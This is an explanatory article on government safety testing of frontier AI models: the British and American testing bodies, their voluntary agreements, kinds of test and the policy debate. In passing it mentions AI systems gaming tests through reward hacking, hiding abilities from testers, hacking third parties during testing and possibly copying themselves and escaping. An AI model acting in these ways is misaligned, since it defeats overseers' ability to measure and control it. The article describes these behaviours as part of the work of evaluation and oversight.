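# Government safety testing of frontier AI: why developers asked for it, what it looks for and who sets the standards

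## Government testing bodies and the tests they run

In government safety testing of frontier AI, a public body examines the most capable AI models, mainly to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. The two main bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither has regulatory powers. Developers, the companies that train these models, give them access by voluntary agreement, often before a model is released to the public. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing. Testing by anyone other than the developer, whether a public body, a private firm or a university, is called third-party testing.

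### Frontier models and sector regulators

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one in 2026. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about protein synthesis. When set up as an agent, it can also carry out a long series of steps on a computer without a person prompting each one.

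Safety regulation is mostly organized by sector, and sectors by product. In November 2026 the Associated Press contrasted AI with cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can do this because a car has a known use and engineers know roughly what a crash looks like in advance. A frontier model has no comparable set of known uses. A medicines regulator would know what to ask about its medical answers, and a banking regulator about its financial ones, but the developer releases one model for all of these purposes at once. Some of the gravest possible harms, such as an attack that exploits a flaw in widely used software, could affect every sector.

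The expertise needed to test for those harms is scattered too. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page on the centre's mission, the partners for developing and running tests include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the civilian measurement agency that houses the centre.)

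A general testing body can still help sector regulators. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration instructed regulators to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how UK AISI already contributes to British regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

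### The bodies and their names

Both bodies date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each created an AI Safety Institute, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of such institutes, with members from Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union. The British and American institutes also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing.

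The American institute announced its first agreements in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. They covered research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two governments' first joint evaluation was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The June date is inferred from *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice by the advocacy group ARI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "Innovators will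 no longer be limited by these standards."

The mission he set out had changed less than the language. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, track international competition and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026 that the core function had stayed largely the same. Two sources familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing the model testing and research it had done since the Biden administration.

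The centre's third name, CAISSI, very probably comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and its *Careers at CAISSI* both have modification dates of 30 September. The careers page uses the centre's new name, so the name was in use by then. Apart from "SI" in place of "AI", CAISSI's list of tasks is nearly word for word the one that Lutnick issued in 2025.

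The centre's chain of command may be changing more than its mission. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information that Reuters relayed on 12 October (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Lawmakers had drafted bills to establish the centre in law, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Without a statute, a later secretary could presumably remake the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

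### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre, then still CAISI, announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements, described mainly in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, let the government evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Testing can take place in classified settings. Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. NIST also said the agreements leave room to respond quickly as the technology advances.

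The provision for classified settings is notable because Lutnick's 2025 statement gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations only. The two are compatible if CAISI leads the unclassified work and other agencies contribute the classified part. The taskforce seems to operate this way, though NIST did not specify how the work is divided.

NIST said CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total covers assessments made both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer or kind of test.

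Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that all five major American frontier developers now took part in voluntary pre-release testing, though its five did not include Meta, which also trains large models. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

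According to NIST, all of these agreements are voluntary, and so are any changes that a developer makes to a product as a result. Executive Order 14409, which singles out models above a classified threshold of cyber capability, is separate from the agreements.

### A pre-deployment test from start to finish

The first step in testing an unreleased model is an agreement between the developer and the testing body, which is usually already in place because it covers the developer's models in general rather than one product. CAISI has a partnerships team to manage these agreements. Under the agreement, the developer gives the testers access to the model.

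Developers "frequently" give testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities, and they can also hide those abilities from testers. If a model refuses to write a working attack on a piece of software, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. This matters because a clever user might later get past the refusal.

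NIST describes CAISI's cyber evaluations as partly automated and partly human-assisted. They test whether models can find vulnerabilities, write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and automate longer cyber operations. A chemistry and biology team evaluates capabilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules. Another team builds the infrastructure to run large numbers of evaluations quickly, which matters when a release date is near. It also works on ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks. Pass-or-fail scoring gives a model that completes eight steps of a ten-step attack the same zero as a model that completes none, while partial scoring would show how close the first model came to succeeding.

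The testers report their findings to the developer, which can use them to fix weaknesses before release. The results also inform the government's understanding of what AI can do. Some findings are sometimes made public in a system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, and took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at testing. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because developers write the system cards, and a finding that CAISI shared privately or in a classified setting might never appear in one.

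After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the federal government is legally required to heed CAISI's findings. UK AISI also has no direct regulatory powers.

Government testers cannot veto a model's release, but a government can still intervene by other means. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, so it had something close to a veto. CAISI played only a marginal role in those decisions. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and the evaluation seems to have had little influence on what happened.

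Government bodies can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement because anyone may download the model itself, but they can start only after its public release. In 2026, for example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights on 16 June.

### Kinds of test

The word "test" covers four rather different exercises.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, usually with safeguards reduced. The result indicates what a determined and skilful user could get the model to do.

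A safeguard test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts to defeat them. Testers typically use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, and agent hijacking, in which planted text diverts an agent from its user's task.

A behaviour test examines what a model does unprompted or against instructions, rather than what it can do. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

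A human trial compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who use only their existing tools. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift, and it can be small even when the model does well on its own.

CAISSI runs uplift studies, but those it describes publicly concern productivity at work and not the making of weapons.

A single test can serve more than one of these purposes. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark (a standardised test) from its partnership with the centre, which began in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the 600 questions, which cover matters such as molecular design and synthesis, and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly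 harmful requests, but these questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might lead to a useful material or a dangerous one. Correct answers are evidence of a model's capability, and whether it answers questions it has flagged as risky is evidence about its safeguards.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, also spoke of finding out how much uplift a novice could get. The benchmark is at best indirect evidence of that, since it scores models' answers rather than the performance of novices who have read them. Scale keeps the questions private because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, as its policy head Max Fenkell put it, and then score higher than their real ability warrants.

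Agents raise a further difficulty because the final result can look right even when the agent acted wrongly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of booking a flight. The older method checks whether the agent booked the correct flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, and testers would find the mistake only by examining every step. The Associated Press reported that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task this simple.

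## The reasons for government testing and the objections

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* is the fullest early case for outside testing of frontier models. It appeared in March 2024, five months before the US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with developers. Anthropic wanted outsiders to test the largest and most computationally intensive systems, and it expected some form of this testing to become a legal requirement for releasing them widely.

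Under this plan, Anthropic expected governments to carry out "a relatively small number" of legally required tests, mainly for misuse that threatens national security. Private firms would do others, much as accountants audit company books, and universities might run their own testing programmes.

Most of Anthropic's post is a case for outside testing in general, and only part is a case for government testing. Anthropic argued that people won't widely trust a developer that tests its own models, that tests must apply to every frontier developer, and that some questions about dangerous capabilities are classified. It also feared that a major accident would bring hasty regulation, and hoped that countries with shared tests could recognise each other's results.

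### Developers that grade themselves

Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to testing its models and releasing only those that passed. In the post, it conceded that such internal policies were insufficient because they depend on the decisions of individual private companies. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, gave Anthropic's policy 50% for replication by third parties. The company had promised to publish evaluation materials but did not require anyone else to reproduce its findings.

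*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of interest in which the company that wants to launch quickly also decides whether the model is too risky to launch. Its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued more sharply, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that a developer is better off not finding out whether its model can hack. If it builds the most powerful hacking set-up it can around the model, it may learn that the model can hack and that the developer has no way to prevent this. It would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model.

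Outside testers have interests too. Private evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that much of the early evidence on biological risks came from groups funded by a few organisations in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network that has long worried about AI. Government testers don't need a developer's fees, but they answer to politicians. When CAISI officials were asked to report informally to the White House, PBS News ran the story under a headline that mentioned "independence concerns" (*AP sources*, 2026). One remedy is to use several testers with different funders, which is roughly what Anthropic had in mind. The argument from trust therefore supports testing by an outsider, but not necessarily by a government.

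### Tests that bind every developer

A company's own policy does not bind its competitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits always cost something. If only some developers take part, the careful ones bear that cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the least careful. Voluntary agreements do not solve this problem, because a developer can decline to sign.

Only a government can make testing compulsory, but it does not have to run the tests itself. Company law, for example, can require an audit that private accountants carry out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that state agencies or licensed third parties conduct mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

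The main objection is that a power to require tests can become a power to license models. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026 that no single licensing body could handle the range of frontier AI's risks, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

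Supporters of mandatory review can answer objections by narrowing it. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Otherwise, release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the bill would still create something like a limited licence.

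### Classified knowledge

The strongest reason for governments to test models themselves is that they know things other testers may not. Anthropic thought that companies and universities could develop the vast majority of tests, but that some questions involve classified capabilities that only certain governments can assess effectively.

Suppose a model answers a question about the design of a nuclear weapon, and the answer goes further than published work. A government weapons scientist can tell whether it is nonsense or the one step that the open literature leaves out. A physicist without a security clearance may be unable to tell, because she has only the published work to compare it with.

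American law adds to the difficulty. Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. This category, called restricted data, includes information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) confirms that the information need not come from government research.

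In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had collected his material from interviews and public sources. The court still granted a preliminary injunction, because he had combined the material in a way that revealed something not widely known. Zhang and Henderson think the same law may well apply to a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb.

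So a private tester whose test succeeds may produce material that she has no right to hold. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that prompting a model for nuclear secrets could lead to criminal penalties, though the legal questions are new. The offence requires an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, which ought to protect a tester acting in good faith. But on Zhang and Henderson's reading, the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less inferred reason to believe from the danger of the information.

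Chemical and biological testers face a milder form of the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. They often study harmless tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is also classified.

One example of how a government can help began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, started testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic told Axios that it believed no frontier model had been used in a top secret environment before (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification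 level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations from harmless ones. On hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Those figures somewhat overstate its performance, because artificial prompts are clearer than real conversations. But the exercise showed that officials can use secret knowledge to help a private company without revealing the secrets.

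Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that there was much to protect. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is unnecessary if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. One possible reply is that Morland, in the *Progressive* case, didn't start from secret documents either. Nor did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976 and had his work classified. These cases don't show that Claude could do the same, but they do show that the absence of secrets from its training data isn't enough to rule it out. Someone with access to the secrets would have to check.

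A more damaging objection is that classified work can be done outside an agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts, and they don't rely on developers for money. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. That is probably true of most private evaluators but not of these centres. So the need for classified knowledge means a government must control who sees the questions and answers, but either officials or cleared contractors could run the tests.

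Technology might loosen the constraint further. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried a method that hides a tester's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester. Both go into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, and each side must approve what runs there. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours. But the trial used GPT-2, a small model, and a set of biology questions, both already public, so it tested the procedure but not its use on a frontier model with real secrets.

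Outsiders can't check a classified test for mistakes. Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. His principle suits most subjects, but publishing a good weapons test would reveal what a weapon-maker needs to know. That is a reason to limit classified testing to weapons and the most serious cyber capabilities. In its post, Anthropic also asked for outside tests for harmful discrimination and threats to elections, which don't require a security clearance.

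### Accidents and hasty regulation

Anthropic also warned that a major accident or misuse would provoke "knee-jerk" rules that were stifling and ineffective, and argued that it was better to design tests beforehand.

Disasters do bring regulation. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that aviation standards rose sharply after the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. But these examples don't fit well with the second half of Anthropic's warning. Medicine and aerospace are two of the industries whose testing regimes the company cited as precedents, so rules that follow a disaster can evidently turn out well. Fist and colleagues make the plausible forecast that the reaction to an AI disaster would be worse, and fear measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

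The events of June 2026 are a more direct test of whether prior testing reassures governments. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for all customers. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order came three days after Fable's launch and was prompted by a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic said it had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards with UK AISI and private organisations, according to LatestLY's *Why US Blocked Access to Anthropic Fable 5 and Anthropic Mythos 5* (2026). The models stayed offline for 18 days.

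Testing by one government did not prevent abrupt action by another. A defender of testing could reply that the American centre had little influence on the decision, and that officials with a trusted tester of their own might have found a milder response. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) opens with this episode to argue for such a middle course. Even so, the fear of hasty regulation is a weak reason for government testing in particular, because any competent test that prevents an accident, including a developer's own, would serve the same purpose.

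### Recognition between countries

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. A developer then avoids a dozen versions of the same test, and a country without expert testers can rely on the results of one that has them. Governments have to make these agreements themselves, but accredited private laboratories could do the testing.

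Countries are likely to begin by exchanging test results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected the AI safety institutes to share theirs with partners, at least confidentially. Accepting a partner's result as final takes more trust, and the American order of June 2026 suggests this is still far off, although the order was an export control and not a judgment of British testing.

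This reason is also in tension with the argument from classified knowledge. Government testers are most needed for the tests whose questions and results they are least free to share with other countries. Mutual recognition would probably work best for unclassified tests, where the case for government testers is weaker.

### The two-stage design in numbers

Anthropic proposed testing in two stages. Developers would first apply a fast, automated screen that covers many risks and errs on the side of false alarms. If the screen found a possible problem, a more thorough test would follow, probably with human experts.

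An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. The screen catches 98% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, so it sends on 4.9 dangerous models and 28.5 safe ones. The experts catch 90% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. (The fractions are averages over many batches of 100.)

| | Screen first, then experts | Experts test all 100 |
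|---|---|---|
| Models that experts must test | 33.4 | 100 |
| Dangerous models caught | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged at the end | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The screen cuts the expert work by two-thirds and adds only about 0.1 to the number of dangerous models missed. It also reduces final false alarms, because a safe model now has to fail twice to be flagged.

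The screen needs a high catch rate because the experts never see a model that passes it. If it caught only 70% of the dangerous models, the two stages together would miss an average of 1.85 of the five. In Anthropic's design, developers run the screen, so a developer in a hurry could weaken it. Someone else has to check the screen, and the post assigns third parties to audit companies' test procedures.

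The calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, meaning that, among dangerous models and among safe ones, the experts are no more likely to misjudge a model that the screen misjudges than any other. If the errors overlap but each stage's overall error rates stay the same, the number of dangerous models missed stays between 0.5 and 0.6. The number of false alarms can change much more. If the screen flags every safe model that the experts would wrongly flag, the final number of false alarms rises from 1.4 to 4.8, the same as if the experts had tested every model.

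A weakness shared by both stages does far more harm if it lowers their catch rates. If some models can hide their abilities during tests, for example, and each stage therefore catches only half of the dangerous models, the two stages miss 3.75 of the five.

Independence matters most when a developer and a government both test every model and either can raise the alarm. If five models are dangerous and each tester catches 90% of them, an average of 0.05 dangerous models get past both testers when their errors are independent, and 0.5 when they have the same blind spots. In the second case, the second tester adds nothing. A government body that reruns the developer's tests may therefore contribute little. It helps more when it knows something the developer doesn't, as the NNSA did.

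Anthropic's nuclear classifier sorts conversations rather than models, but it is a small real example of a second stage correcting the first. In use, it wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news. A later step that reviewed several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

### What a pass is worth

A model that passes a test may still be dangerous, and the certificate may make people less careful. In the invented example, a model that clears both stages has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before testing. That large drop depends on the assumed catch rates, which nobody knows for real frontier models.

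Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, safety isn't a property of a model. A phishing email is an ordinary email whose link leads somewhere malicious. The model writing it has no access to the linked page, so it could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that testers should not ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineers judge a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds, while tests of frontier models typically assess dangers apart from any specific application.

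*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that some precautions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. Kapoor and Narayanan are themselves more open to testing than their own title suggests. They want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, for example with a model that automates a complex cyberattack from start to finish, and they recommend that third parties lead this work. A capability test is easier to defend as a warning than as a safety certificate, because finding a dangerous ability is informative even if failing to find one proves little.

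A passing result can also go out of date. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by thezvi, notes that the version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that UK AISI first examined was substantially weaker than the final one. Repeated testing is the obvious answer, though it means more work for everyone.

A model can also do harm before its release, and a test just before launch, however good, comes too late to prevent that. Taylor notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing in 2026. Such accidents undermine the comparison with food, cars and medicines that Anthropic used in its post. Korzekwa had objected to that way of thinking a year before the post, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023).

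### Small firms and open-weight developers

Tests take time and money, which large companies can spare more easily. Anthropic acknowledged that an accurate but cumbersome testing regime would favour developers with greater resources. It proposed testing only a narrow set of the largest systems and keeping the number of mandatory tests small.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead uses a cyber threshold. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) judged that cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones fell below it for now. This answers the objection only temporarily, because a fixed threshold will cover more small developers as their models improve.

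Having no route to a government test may also hurt small developers. Zhang and Henderson note that informal conversations with officials can work for a handful of large laboratories, but smaller ones will need a clear process as they approach the same capabilities. For these developers, public testing has an advantage over private audits because taxpayers can cover the cost, whereas an auditor usually charges the company it examines.

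Preventing misuse is harder for open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. If Anthropic finds that people can seriously misuse one of its models, it can filter requests or vet customers. An open-weight developer must build resistance to misuse into the model itself, and that resistance must survive further training by strangers. Anthropic recognised how burdensome this would be. It also admitted that, as a seller of closed models, it was "not an impartial actor", and it wanted legitimate third parties to define a narrow set of serious misuses and test both open and closed models for them.

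Kapoor and Narayanan would ask how much risk an open model adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. They had helped to find that this marginal risk was low for one cyber task, automatically detecting software vulnerabilities. That is still a good question, but the answer has probably changed. In the first month of restricted testing in 2026, Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. If an open model reached that level, nobody could recall it after release. Testing before release therefore matters most for developers of open models, though they would also find it most burdensome to act on a bad result.

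### Private auditors as an alternative

If most of Anthropic's reasons require only that the tester be an outsider, private auditors might do most of the work. Brundage and colleagues described this alternative in January 2026. Their auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against standards, with access to confidential material such as model internals, training processes and governance records. They would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models and uses them internally.

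The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, is the near-term goal for leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The argument against relying mainly on governments is that most struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, adapt to new kinds of model and match the industry's pace. Brundage and colleagues also warn against giving any single institution too much power over AI oversight. Yet they credit two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Private evaluators could not have replaced these bodies at the end of 2025, because most had only an ordinary user's access to models, while government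 institutes had taken part in some of the few trials of deeper access.

The other weakness is that auditors may depend financially on the companies they audit. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose collapse exposed failures by their auditors, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI could face the same problem because the industry consists of a few large companies. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want other ways of paying for audits, but these remain to be worked out. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let developers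 pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI or hope to, among them AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. Ball, also a contributor, proposed that the government pay for specialised national-security tests and that private bodies verify most other claims. He named those three organisations as early examples of such bodies. Anthropic made a similar proposal in 2024.

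Governments would still need expertise if private auditors did the auditing. Brundage and colleagues want public authorities to set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, and an official can't recognise a negligent audit without knowing what a good one involves. They suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could work as fast as the private sector, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They designed their framework for closed models and say that only part of it applies to models with open weights.

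## What developers asked for, and how far self-interest explains it

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as one showing that it can't copy itself and escape.

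Companies rarely ask for an authority to license them, and critics soon suspected a commercial motive. Rules can hold back smaller rivals or displace stricter rules, and government tests may reassure customers. Others believe the developers really do fear what their products might do. The requests have changed several times since 2023, and the companies have had several chances to act on them, so there is some evidence for both views.

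### Requests from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic made a more detailed request in June 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, invited comments on AI accountability. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* called for compulsory red teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults) by outsiders before release. It suggested that NIST could organise this centrally, or that independent researchers could do it through online access. It also called for developers to be required to register large training runs with their government in advance.

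Under Anthropic's proposal, if a model exceeded a risk threshold and lacked adequate safeguards, deployment would halt and regulators would review the model. Anthropic did not specify who would order the halt. It suggested reviewing any model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) until testers could measure dangerous capabilities directly.

Some of these requests came from experience. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had been working with Anthropic since November 2022 to test whether Anthropic's models could survive and spread on their own. Anthropic reported that such auditors still relied heavily on the developer's staff, and that ordinary customer access was too shallow for a serious audit. It proposed temporarily placing auditors inside companies, an idea Dario Amodei revived in 2026. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement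 for the British government later in 2023, Anthropic again asked for a larger role for NIST.

The requests became milder in 2025, after the Trump administration took office. In March, in its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic advised the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, develop national-security tests for powerful models and give the testers classified computing facilities, but didn't ask for compulsory testing. In July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish their safety plans and summaries of their own tests, and that lying about compliance be illegal. It warned against rigid government standards because evaluation methods become outdated within months.

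After testifying to a House committee in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark submitted written answers in September urging Congress to establish CAISI permanently in law (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). He conceded that Anthropic knew less about national security than the government did.

Clark also wanted CAISI to test foreign models before they spread. He reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The difference is real, but the Claude models also did not refuse about half of the questions. These results also came from a company testing its competitor, which is a good reason to want a neutral tester.

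Altman retreated further than Anthropic. In May 2025, two years after asking for licences, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic again called for compulsory testing in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its new proposals, argued that transparency alone was no longer enough because the company's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The full proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), set out duties for developers and a choice of powers for government.

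The rules would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would normally be exempt, however large its model. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic had suggested to NTIA, but the revenue threshold is five times the $100 million Anthropic suggested in July 2025.

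Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging an outside evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the most capable models and to unredacted risk reports, and would publish a review, including any disagreements. Anthropic worried that companies would shop for a lenient evaluator, so it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. A government body might eventually supplement or replace these private evaluators.

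On who could stop a release, Anthropic offered options rather than a single design. In the main one, an agency could act if

- required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek restrictions on a model already in use.

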